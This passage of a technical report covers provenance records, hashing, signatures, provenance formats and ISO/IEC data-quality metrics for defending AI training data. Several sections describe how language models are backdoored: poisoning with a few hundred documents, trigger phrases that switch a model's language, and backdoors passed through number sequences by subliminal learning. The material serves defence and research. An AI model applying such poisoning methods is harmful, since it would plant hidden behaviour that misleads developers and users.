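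An intruder replaces file C with a doctored photograph whose hash is 15. The value for C and D becomes 82, and the root becomes 20. Anyone who kept the old root can see that the dataset has changed. With the whole old tree, they can also find the file by comparing the two trees from the top down. The left half still gives 74, so the change is on the right, where only C's hash differs.

The company can also use the tree to give a short proof that a file belongs to the dataset, without showing anyone the other files. Suppose a photographer holds file C and knows the published root, 27. The company sends two hashes, 33 (file D) and 74 (files A and B together). The photographer hashes C to get 80, combines it with 33 to get 83, then combines 74 with 83 to get 27, which matches the published root.

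An attacker could break the toy function in minutes because it has only 97 possible results, while SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷. The proof grows very slowly with the dataset. Eight files need three hashes, and a billion need 30, which take up less than a kilobyte. Proving that a file is absent is harder, because an ordinary tree has no entries for files that were left out. A proof of membership shows only that a file is on the list. Linking a trained model to that list requires other methods, which a later section describes.

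### What a signature adds

A hash's security depends on where it is stored. An intruder who can replace a photograph on the delivery firm's server can probably also replace the hash posted beside it.

A digital signature lets others detect changes to the record. The firm keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on the record, which anyone with the public key can check. Nobody can produce a valid signature for a changed record without the private key. The firm should sign the whole record, including the root of the tree. If it signs only the footage, somebody could edit the source or the licence without invalidating the signature.

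The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries write joint guidance, explains that a recipient can conclude from a signature that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. A signature does not prove that the information was true. If the delivery firm writes "Lisbon" in a note when the vans were in Porto, and then signs it, the signature will still verify. The signature still has some value, because the firm will find it hard to deny having written the note unless someone stole its key.

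### Four formats

A company that buys datasets from many suppliers wants each supplier to provide the same fields in a machine-readable format. Several groups have written such formats, which differ mostly because each group wrote for different users.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of businesses, wrote its Data Provenance Standards for companies that buy, share and clear data for use. Version 1.0.0 has 22 fields, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from a third-party demonstration project: eight on where the data came from, six on how it was created and eight on how people may use it. The baseline information listed in Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* includes the issuer, dates, method, privacy level, places of storage and processing, and licence. The list has no content hash, so a buyer with a complete record could still be unable to tell whether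 the delivered file is the one described.

OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, announced that it would turn these standards into a formal technical standard, with backers including Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter* planned records down to individual database columns and publication by late 2025, but the draft in OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) is dated 7 May 2026, and public review ran until 12 June. The charter excludes tagging misinformation, on the grounds that such judgements go beyond provenance and users should make them separately. That seems reasonable, but it means that a dataset with a flawless provenance record could still contain many false claims, for example about medicines.

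Croissant comes from MLCommons, a consortium that writes benchmarks and other shared tools for machine learning. Researchers use it to publish datasets that others can find and load with a few lines of code. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (version 1.1, 2026) requires a name, description, licence, creator, web address and publication date for each dataset. It recommends a version number, and strongly recommends a SHA-256 hash for every file in a versioned dataset. Version 1.1 also adopts PROV for provenance. A publisher can attach a PROV record to a whole dataset, one file, one field or one value, so each label in a set of images can be linked to the annotator who wrote it. The specification's example also records the annotator's age and gender, so very detailed records can create a privacy problem.

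CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for bills of materials, the machine-readable lists of components that software makers give their customers. Both formats come from software security and licence management, and added datasets later. CycloneDX treats a dataset as a component of type "data", which can have a supplier, licence, hashes, a sensitivity label and a pedigree listing the components it was derived from. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for AI bills of materials in CycloneDX, lists training datasets this way and links to fuller external documentation. SPDX added dataset fields in version 3.0, including free-text descriptions of how people collected and prepared the data, so the edition that ISO published in 2021 lacks them. BSI's *TR-03183-2* (2025), a guideline from Germany's cybersecurity agency, sets CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1 as the minimum versions.

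All four formats have a place for a licence. They differ more in the fields that matter for security:

| Format | Main users | Hash of the data | Processing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Provenance Standards 1.0.0 | Companies that trade data | Not among the baseline fields | Method of creation and links to earlier sources |
| Croissant 1.1 | Researchers and dataset repositories | Optional, for each file | Optional PROV graph, down to single values |
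| CycloneDX | Software makers, buyers and security teams | Optional, for each component | Optional pedigree of ancestors and changes |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | The same, and licence reviewers | Optional, for each component | Optional free text |

Croissant comes closest to the record built above, but a dataset can conform to it with no hash and no history at all.

### Governments and bills of materials for AI

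According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in 2023 that software bills of materials should capture AI models and their dependencies, "including data". This has been awkward to put into practice because the general rules for these lists suit software better than data.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with the NSA and agencies from more than a dozen countries, updates those general rules. It adds a hash of each component and a signature from the list's author. However, it defines the hash as that of an "executable" component, and a folder of photographs isn't executable. It also defines a dependency as a component that another needs to operate. A trained model runs without its training data, so on a literal reading the data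 isn't a dependency. CISA accepts that AI systems may need more, such as the information in "data cards", but adds no elements for them and refers readers to the G7 guidance.

In its May 2026 guidance, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists ten elements for each dataset: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. "Provenance" includes the dataset's origin, collection method, creator, and processing and labelling steps. "Dependencies" covers the software used to make the dataset and any other dataset from which it largely derives.

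The list is good for an inventory but leaves some gaps for someone investigating an attack. It has separate elements for a model's version, date and hash algorithm, but none of these for a dataset. Without a retrieval date, the developer in the opening example could learn that the training data included the website, but not whether the crawler visited during the two weeks in question. The dataset hash covers the whole dataset file, so it can't show which item changed. The guidance is also voluntary, and the group calls it a first step.

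NIST is working on documentation for readers outside the developer's organisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes a draft with practical templates for datasets and models, which NIST plans to submit to a standards organisation as the starting point for a voluntary standard. NIST had asked reviewers in its *Extended Outline* (2025) which parts of the templates should be required, recommended or suggested. The answer will matter because many fields in the existing formats are optional. NIST took comments on the July 2026 draft until 16 September and said that the next revision might be the final one.

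### How records fare in practice

The best-known check on real records is *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), an audit of the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, from 44 collections, that developers use for fine-tuning. It compared the licence listed on popular hosting sites with what the datasets' creators had written. The sites listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets, and the researchers put the error rate above 50%.

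Much of the missing information existed in the original papers and code pages. When the researchers checked these, the share of datasets with no stated licence fell to about 30%. So most of the omissions arose somewhere between the dataset's creator and the download page.

This audit does not directly address poisoning, and it covered fine-tuning sets rather than the far larger crawls used in pre-training. But a licence is among the easiest entries to record correctly, because it is short, the creator usually chooses it from a standard list, and lawyers care about it. Retrieval times and code versions have none of these advantages, so they are probably recorded no more accurately.

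A second audit by the same initiative, published in 2024, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used ones carried non-commercial restrictions. The datasets' stated licences often omitted the terms attached to the original material.

The tools have improved since then. The Open Data Institute counts more than 400,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, a format that requires a licence field. This requirement should reduce omissions but not necessarily errors because, as MLCommons explains, a repository can generate the Croissant file from existing documentation such as a data card. If the card lists the wrong licence, the machine-readable Croissant file will too.

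Even the specification contains an error of this kind. Its opening example gives two files "sha256" values of 32 characters each, but a SHA-256 hash has 64. An MD5 hash has 32 characters, and MD5 is an older type for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash. Software that checked the files as instructed would report a mismatch, and a user might well respond by turning the check off.

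### Where recording breaks

Every chain of records starts with a statement that has to be taken on trust. The delivery firm can sign for its own footage, but nobody signs for the photographs from public websites. The company can truthfully record a photograph's address, time and hash without knowing who took it or whether they had doctored it. At best, it can note that this information is missing. CISA asks people who write bills of materials to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. Doing the same for datasets would help, since a blank field could mean either.

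The expired-domain attack showed that linked content is another weak point. Hashes help with fixed files, but some data is supposed to change. For "live" datasets, MLCommons recommends not hashing a file until updates to it have stopped, because an outdated hash would cause false alarms. This leaves the newest data least protected. The specification's example of daily snapshots suggests a solution. If the road-sign company saves each night's photographs to a new file without editing it later, the company can hash the file immediately and record exactly which files each retrained model used.

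Records also get separated from the data. A Croissant description is normally stored in a separate file from the images or text, so someone who downloads the images, crops them and uploads the result elsewhere can accidentally leave the description behind. A later user can recover the record by searching for the images' hashes if the images are unchanged, but cropping changes the hashes, so the user then needs a note from the person who cropped them.

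### The cost of item-level records

Detailed records of a picture dataset take up little space compared with the pictures themselves, although storage is the most practical objection to keeping them. COYO-700M has roughly 750 million pictures. A 32-byte hash for each comes to 24 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, and a fuller record of one kilobyte per picture comes to 750 gigabytes.

Recording history is harder for text because the items are small. The poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens, or roughly 7 kilobytes. One kilobyte of history adds about 15% to such a document. If ten processing steps each add a kilobyte, the history is larger than the text.

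Much of that history is repetitive, though. If the same filter ran on a million pages, one entry can describe the run, and each page needs only a reference to it. PROV graphs allow this, and Croissant lets a publisher describe a whole file once and use item-level entries only for things that vary between items, such as the annotator. The company can also avoid storing intermediate versions if it keeps the original data, the code and the settings, but it would then have to rerun the steps when a question comes up. As noted above, this doesn't work for human labels or text that a language model has rewritten.

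The essential facts about each web page are usually recorded already. Common Crawl stores the address, time and a hash with each page it fetches, and the Open Data Institute lists Common Crawl among the new adopters of Croissant. A developer can point back to the archive with a 16-byte identifier for each document, which takes 16 gigabytes for a billion documents. The main difficulty is ensuring that every program in the pipeline keeps the identifier, especially when removing duplicates. If the same text appears on fifty sites and the software keeps one copy, it should keep all fifty identifiers. Otherwise, an investigator may find no trace of the site that was attacked.

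Records can also save time. IBM, which says it co-created the Alliance's standards, tested them in its own process for clearing data for use. The OASIS charter reports that clearance took 58% less time for data from third parties and 62% less for IBM's own. These figures come from a company with a stake in the standards, and they measure the speed of internal approvals rather than storage or security. They still suggest that a company may want such records for ordinary business reasons.

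Bobbit advises organisations to start small, with high-risk and high-value datasets. This works well for a contractor's labels or a purchased collection, where there may be only a few thousand files and a known person to ask. It helps less with a web crawl, which is usually a developer's largest dataset and the one strangers can most easily influence.

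## What a record of origin lets a defender do

### Looking up a reported attack

Suppose a security researcher reports that a page on a home-repair site carried malicious text from 3 to 17 March, and that the site's owner has since removed it.

A developer searches its records for the address and finds that its crawler fetched the page five times. The page's owner supplies a clean copy with a hash beginning 9c1e, and the researcher has saved a malicious copy with a hash beginning 4b70.

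| Retrieved | Start of hash | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 9c1e | Clean |
| 5 March | 4b70 | Malicious |
| 11 March | 9c1e | Clean, despite the date |
| 19 March | 4b70 | Malicious, although the attack had supposedly ended |
| 2 April | e205 | Unknown, so someone has to read the stored text |

Going by the times alone, the developer would have discarded the harmless copy from 11 March and kept the malicious one from 19 March. Reported dates are often approximate, because the researcher knows only when they first and last saw the text. A site can also show different text to different visitors, so a crawler may receive a clean page during an attack.

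A matching hash is close to conclusive evidence that two copies are identical, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence of tampering. The copy from 2 April may differ from the clean one only in an advert or a printed date. Hashing the extracted text as well as the raw page avoids some of these false alarms. It also lets the developer search the whole dataset for the malicious text's hash and find identical copies at unreported addresses.

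ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends ("should") recording at least the source and retrieval time of public data, and its stated reason is this kind of lookup. The accompanying requirement ("shall") covers how developers obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it, so a developer can conform without recording any times. The standard explicitly requires hashes only for model components that the developer releases to others, so a developer who records every recommended field could still misjudge the copies from 11 and 19 March.

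A malicious page in the crawl may never have reached a model. In Graf and colleagues' tests, filters removed most of the planted messages that survived text extraction. The developer therefore also needs lineage records to see whether the page passed filtering, which dataset versions contain it and which models were trained on those versions.

### Removing, retraining and restoring

Deleting the two malicious copies protects only future models. Two documents are probably harmless by themselves, since even 100 failed in the gibberish experiment. But someone who altered one page may well have altered others, and the developer should search for those before deciding what to do about models it has already trained.

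The quickest remedy is to go back to a version of the model saved before it was trained on the poisoned data. This requires a record of which data each saved version was trained on, and it loses whatever the model learned after that version was saved. ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan, but it only recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state".

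Retraining from scratch on cleaned data is more thorough, but it's very expensive for a large model and can fail. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that any poison the developer hasn't identified will put the backdoor into the new model too. As with filters, the result depends on how many poisoned documents remain, not on what share the developer finds.

Repairing the poisoned model takes less computation than training a new one, but the results are mixed. Further training on clean data slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoor, but it also made the model less likely to react to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so a tester would be less likely to find the backdoor by chance. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes retraining a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model on the same data without the poison. When the researchers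 first reset one type of layer to its original weights, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 27%. Without such a reset, the model failed to recover properly, which is a good reason to keep the original weights.

Unlearning methods adjust a trained model to cancel the effect of particular examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports good results with models that summarise text and calls the method a practical alternative to full retraining. But *MUBox* (2025), which compared several unlearning methods on image classifiers, found that success varied a lot with the type of attack, even when the model's owner knew exactly which examples were bad.

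### Filtering by source

Records of origin can also help before anyone has reported an attack. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed using them to filter training data. An attacker can usually take over only some of the sources, so the bad examples should cluster by source. Removing everything from a bad source at once should have a visible effect on the model, even though one bad example may barely change it.

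The method goes through the sources one at a time:

1. Group the data by a recorded feature, such as the device or account it came from.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on everything except one group.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on test data.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, discard the group. Then move on to the next.

In the first variant, the developer uses a set of examples known to be good as the test data. The second variant is for developers who trust none of their data. They split each group at random, half for training and half for testing. When they judge a group, they remove it from both the training and test data, because otherwise data from a malicious source could influence the evaluation of that source.

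Baracaldo and colleagues illustrated this with a small simulation of 200 good points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poisoned points from only the training half improved the model, but its measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the test half still contained wrong answers that the poisoned model had learned to give. Removing them from both halves raised measured accuracy to 93%. This simulation is the only evidence they gave for the second variant.

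The first variant received fuller testing, on simulated networks of devices that each sent in data. With two compromised devices and ten honest ones, one attack cut accuracy by about 20%. The filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to help, and with 280 the model was nearly as accurate as one trained on unpoisoned data. On handwritten digits, under a different attack, 150 trusted examples were enough.

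Results were more uneven when the share of compromised devices varied. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, when each device contributed 50 examples:

| Devices compromised | No filter | Filter by source | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

With two categories, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. When 10% of the devices were compromised, the filter did slight harm, presumably because it excluded uncompromised devices. The good result with 50% compromised doesn't look dependable either, because the filter stopped helping at that level when each device contributed 100 examples.

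The experiments also assumed that compromised devices sent only poisoned data and that sources acted independently. The researchers left collusion to future work. An attacker who puts one poisoned document on each of 250 websites defeats the method, because removing any one site leaves the other 249 documents in place and the backdoor intact. Even if the attacker put all the poison on one site, the filter might miss it, because it looks for lower accuracy, which a backdoor need not cause. A developer also could not train a separate model for each of the millions of sites in a web crawl.

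The road-sign company could still use the method by grouping its photographs by annotator or by which of the four collections they came from. Grouping by a different feature may also reveal that poison which looks thinly spread has a common source. For example, 250 comments on 250 sites may all come from one account, or 250 domains may all have changed hands in the same month. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest grouping by location, firmware version or several features at once. A feature can only be used this way if somebody recorded it when collecting the data.

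### From a bad output back to the data

The first sign of poisoning is often a mistake by the model. For example, the road-sign company's model might classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The company then has to trace the mistake back to the photographs that caused it, without a reported address or date to look up.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this that sorts the training examples into two clusters by how each one affects the model's parameters. It then makes a copy of the model forget one cluster, through a little extra training, and shows it the stickered sign. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the forgotten cluster played no part in the attack and the company can rule it out. The process repeats on the remaining examples until it can't rule out any more. In the attacks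 the researchers examined in detail, this took at most four rounds.

Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified as poisoned were poisoned (its precision), and it found at least 96.8% of all poisoned examples (its recall). Shan and colleagues put particular weight on precision because a false positive could lead to a false accusation. The method identifies photographs, and the company then needs its provenance records to find out which vendor supplied them or which server an intruder broke into.

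These figures come from favourable conditions. The investigator had all the training data and an example of the attack, and a tenth of the data was poisoned in the tests with mislabelled poison. The figures don't show that the method could find 250 documents among billions. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look for the malicious contributor instead of the individual example, in a setting where many participants jointly train one model. Identifying the contributor may be more useful to a developer deciding which supplier to drop.

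Tools for large language models can search much more data, but most are designed to answer a different question. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. The system searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train one of the open OLMo models and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer, because its builders sorted the text in advance, much like an index. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents that contain them, usually with the original web address. It would be a good starting point for the lookup described above.

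However, matching text does not prove that a page caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The model may have learned a sentence from many other pages that word it differently, and the matching page may have had no effect. The cause may also share no wording with the output. If a trigger makes a model switch to German, for example, the German text will probably match harmless German pages. But if a hijacked agent contacts an attacker's server, a search for the server's address could well lead to the poison.

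Several studies show that the training text that best matches a model's output may not be what caused it. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, the true source no longer ranked first for longer snippets, because every new name interrupted the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by an OLMo model and found that only about 1% of the copied text was in the decision itself, while most was in the reasoning before it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the examples with the most influence on a model's answer to a factual question don't always state the fact, although this mismatch shrinks as models get larger.

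Attribution methods try to measure influence directly, by estimating how the output would change if a training example had been left out or given more weight. They can do very well in small tests. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly 100% precision in finding poisoned examples that made up 5% of a 5,000-example fine-tuning set, although older methods did poorly on the same task because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) sets a harder test, in which harmless examples also contain the trigger, so a method that only searches for the trigger will wrongly flag them.

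For large language models in general, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which attribution estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data. The most direct check is to retrain without the suspect documents and see whether the behaviour goes away. Few developers could afford that for a full-sized model, so for now attribution is better at identifying documents that may have caused a behaviour than at proving that they did.

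### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. For example, Clarke and colleagues' number lists made a model answer in German. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) and studies by several other groups have since built on their design.

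The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue short sequences of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about owls, and ask it to name its favourite animal. Its answer is "owl" far more often than before the fine-tuning.

In the original experiments, the student acquired the teacher's preference only when both came from the same base model, the pretrained model that developers adapt into more specialised versions. For instance, a Qwen model did not acquire the preference from GPT-4.1. A plausible explanation is that two copies of one model have the same internal links between owls and certain numbers, so learning the teacher's numbers also makes the student favour owls more.

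Later work suggests that sharing a base helps a lot but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) trained students on number sequences from small teachers that differed in one respect at a time. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any comparison student, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the bases differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, with a median gain among them of 0.8 points.

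When students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base. A developer who trains on another model's probabilities therefore can't rely on a different base for protection. Someone who downloads a file of text gets no probabilities, so whether the two models share a base still matters a lot for them.

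Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. The effect depended heavily on the opening instructions. One student model trained under a ChatGPT-style instruction mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested under the same instruction, but in about 1% when tested under Qwen's. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model instead of a small adapter, so they concluded that it was an artifact of adapters.

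That conclusion now looks wrong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that smaller adapters transferred more. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, the student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. This is a concern because many companies use small adapters to save money.

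The same channel that passes on a harmless fondness for owls can also carry a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number sequences. The student model answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. However, it had learned from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which a text file doesn't contain. When the researchers used only the text, they needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

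Content filters help little here because the dataset contains no names, French or mentions of owls for them to find. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that standard data audits would miss the signal. In principle, the signal can sometimes be detected. Tang and colleagues showed that in one family of small models, merely copying how often the teacher used each number preserved 40–92% of the transfer. But an inspector would have to know what a normal teacher's numbers looked like, and therefore which model the teacher was.

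If a provenance record names the model that generated the training data (the teacher), along with its version and base model, a developer can test the teacher directly or avoid using its data to train a student model with the same base. The base matters more than the product name, because products with different names can share a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found signs that traits could pass between two variants of OLMo 3, a standard assistant and a model trained to reason at length. If someone later discovers a backdoor in the teacher, the developer can use the record to find all the data that teacher generated.

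Testing the teacher can miss a backdoor, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never set it off. The teacher's training data also matters. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers with similar preferences passed them on to quite different degrees, depending on how their training documents had expressed the preference. A full record would therefore cover at least the teacher's training data as well, and suppliers of synthetic data may not have that information. Trying to identify the teacher afterwards from the finished student is a poor substitute. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025), which attempts this for image models, warns that it may be less reliable when the teacher had only limited influence.

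### Poison from a reputable source

A record of origin doesn't stop poisoned data that comes from a reputable source and is correctly documented. If someone makes a malicious edit to Wikipedia just before the site publishes its regular copy, a developer who downloads that copy will record the right address, time and hash. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposed signed records for datasets, software and models. These would reveal tampering after the signature, but they wouldn't reveal this edit because it was made before the data was signed.

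The objection is correct about detection. ETSI's standard calls for records because developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The records are useful once somebody has noticed the problem. Wikipedia's edit history shows when the malicious sentence appeared and disappeared, and the developer's record shows which published copy each model trained on. With both, the developer can determine within minutes whether a model is affected. Without its own record, the developer would have to search every dataset it has ever used, if it still has them.

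A record of origin helps only if someone notices the poison. It can do harm if the developer treats good documentation as a reason to skip other checks. Baracaldo and colleagues' filter evaluates a source only by its effect on the model, regardless of its reputation. Similarly, developers would be wise to check the content of a well-documented encyclopedia as carefully as that of an anonymous forum.

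## How data quality is measured

A developer can check what a dataset contains without knowing where it came from. The developer usually chooses the properties that matter for the intended use, such as accuracy or completeness, and calculates a score for each. The main international standard for such scores is ISO/IEC 5259.

### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

The series has five main parts:

| Part | Subject | Content |
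|---|---|---|
| 1 (2024) | Terms | Overview, definitions and examples |
| 2 (2024) | Measures | Quality characteristics, formulas for scoring them and guidance on reporting |
| 3 (2024) | Management | Requirements for running a quality-management process |
| 4 (2024) | Process | Steps for preparing data, including labelling, for different kinds of machine learning |
| 5 (2025) | Governance | How an organisation's directors oversee the rest |

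In part 2, ISO/IEC lists 23 data quality characteristics. Accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness concern the data itself. Nine characteristics, including balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness, are additions to an older general model, ISO/IEC 25012. The list includes traceability but not integrity, security or confidentiality, although the older model includes confidentiality.

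Part 3 sets requirements for managing quality. It defines no detailed process, methods or metrics, according to the catalogue entry for its European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024).

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European edition of part 2, repeats the international text unchanged. Adoption alone doesn't make it a harmonised standard. A separate European draft on AI datasets, which appears in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, has its own metrics.

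### Scores for ten photographs

Suppose the road-sign company takes ten photographs from its dataset and asks an expert to look at each one. The dataset contains each photograph's label, time and light. The last column is the expert's answer.

| Photo | Label | Time | Light | Sign the expert sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | 09:10 | day | stop |
| 2 | stop | 11:45 | day | stop |
| 3 | stop | 13:20 | day | stop |
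| 4 | stop | 14:05 | day | speed limit |
| 5 | stop | 15:30 | day | stop |
| 6 | stpo | 10:00 | day | stop |
| 7 | speed limit | 12:15 | day | speed limit |
| 8 | speed limit | 23:40 | day | speed limit |
| 9 | speed limit | 16:00 | – | speed limit |
| 10 | give way | 22:50 | night | give way |

*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) explains that most ISO/IEC measures are a ratio A/B, where A is the number of items that meet a requirement and B is the number of items to which it applies.

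| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Filled cells / required cells | 29/30 = 97% |
| Syntactic accuracy | Labels on the allowed list / all labels | 9/10 = 90% |
| Semantic accuracy | Labels that match the photograph / all labels | 8/10 = 80% |
| Consistency | Photos whose time and light agree / photos that have both | 8/9 = 89% |
| Balance | Photos in the smallest category / photos in the largest | 1/5 = 20% |
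| Coverage | Sign types present / sign types needed | 3/4 = 75% |

Photo 4 shows why accuracy needs two measures. "Stop" is a valid label, so it passes the syntactic check, but it's wrong for that picture. Photo 8 fails the consistency check because 23:40 isn't daytime. Photo 9 has no entry for light, so it lowers completeness but isn't counted in the consistency calculation.

The balance and coverage scores use the expert's labels. The balance formula is a simple substitute, because part 2's balance measures deal with properties such as the brightness and resolution of images and the number in each category. The coverage formula comes from ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), which proposes formulas for 18 properties of data. Here the company needs four sign types, and "no entry" is missing from the data.

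Coverage doesn't measure whether the dataset has the right proportion of each type of sign. Suppose that on the company's roads 20% of signs are stop signs, 50% speed limits, 20% give-way signs and 10% no-entry signs. In the photographs, the shares are 50%, 40%, 10% and 0%. The differences add up to 60 percentage points. Every excess in one category is a shortfall in another, so halving the total avoids counting the same mismatch twice. That leaves 30 points, and the dataset scores 70% for matching the roads. Part 2 also has a representativeness ratio, but Jung and colleagues class it among the measures that software can't calculate without an expert's judgement. Somebody has to decide which roads, seasons and types of sign matter.

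A developer can also raise a score without improving the data. If the company adds four copies of its only give-way photograph, the balance score rises from 20% to 80%. In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, a paper on collecting data from vehicles, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) warn that simply duplicating rare categories doesn't fix an imbalance and can make the model worse. Measuring the similarity between photographs would reveal the copies, which is a good reason to report several measures together.

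### What the formulas leave open

ISO/IEC's formula for syntactic accuracy divides the number of syntactically accurate values by the number of values that should be accurate. This ratio is easy to calculate once somebody has decided which values are accurate, but the standard doesn't explain how to decide. Jung and colleagues report that organisations hardly use such measures, largely for this reason.

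Twenty of the measures were implemented in software. Seven need only the data, such as counts of blank entries. The other 13 need something to compare the data with, such as a list of valid labels or a normal range. An expert can supply this, or the software can learn it from a set of data that is already clean. Learning it from data is a serious limitation for a developer worried about poisoning, because if an attacker has reached the "clean" set, the software will learn to treat poisoned data as normal.

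When ETSI scored a public NASA dataset of simulated jet engines, it had no true temperatures to compare the readings with. It instead checked whether 192 readings from one sensor stayed within three standard deviations of their own average. They all did, so ETSI recorded an accuracy of 100%. If the sensor had read one degree too high throughout, the average would also have been one degree higher and the score would have been the same.

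ETSI gives the expected temperature range as 640–645 degrees Celsius in one place and 640–645 degrees Rankine in another, although 640 degrees Rankine is about 82 degrees Celsius. This inconsistency did not affect the score. ETSI did take a quarter off the traceability score because the dataset's documentation left the units of some sensors ambiguous.

### The German catalogue

QUAIDAL is a catalogue of quality criteria for AI training data from the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), it aims to turn the abstract requirements of EU law into building blocks, measures, and metrics and methods. A development team starts with the quality it needs, chooses actions to achieve it, then picks a way to check the result. The BSI released a first draft on 1 July 2025 and invited developers to propose additions. According to heise online's *Data quality*,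 the catalogue has ten criteria and 143 metrics and methods.

The goal of representativeness, one of the ten, is for the data to reflect the population on which the system will work. The recommended actions include recording as many relevant characteristics as possible, weighting subgroups deliberately and making sure that rare combinations appear. For the road-sign company, that could mean listing every sign type in every light condition and counting how many of these combinations the photographs include. ETSI's coverage formula would then serve as the metric. Four sign types in two light conditions make eight combinations, and the ten photographs cover four of them (stop by day, speed limit by day and night, and give way by night), or 50%.

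The catalogue is mainly for providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. According to heise online, the BSI summarises the Act as requiring data that is relevant, representative, accurate and complete. The Act itself is less absolute. Jung and colleagues report that Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently" representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. A provider therefore has to argue whether 50% coverage is enough for its system, and there is no formula for deciding this. Following the catalogue also doesn't give a presumption of compliance, because it isn't a harmonised standard.

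The BSI also says that good training data should provide resistance to manipulation. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) similarly links data quality to Article 10 and Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Whether quality checks help against an attacker is partly an empirical question that depends on how many accidental errors the data already contains.

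### Errors in respected datasets

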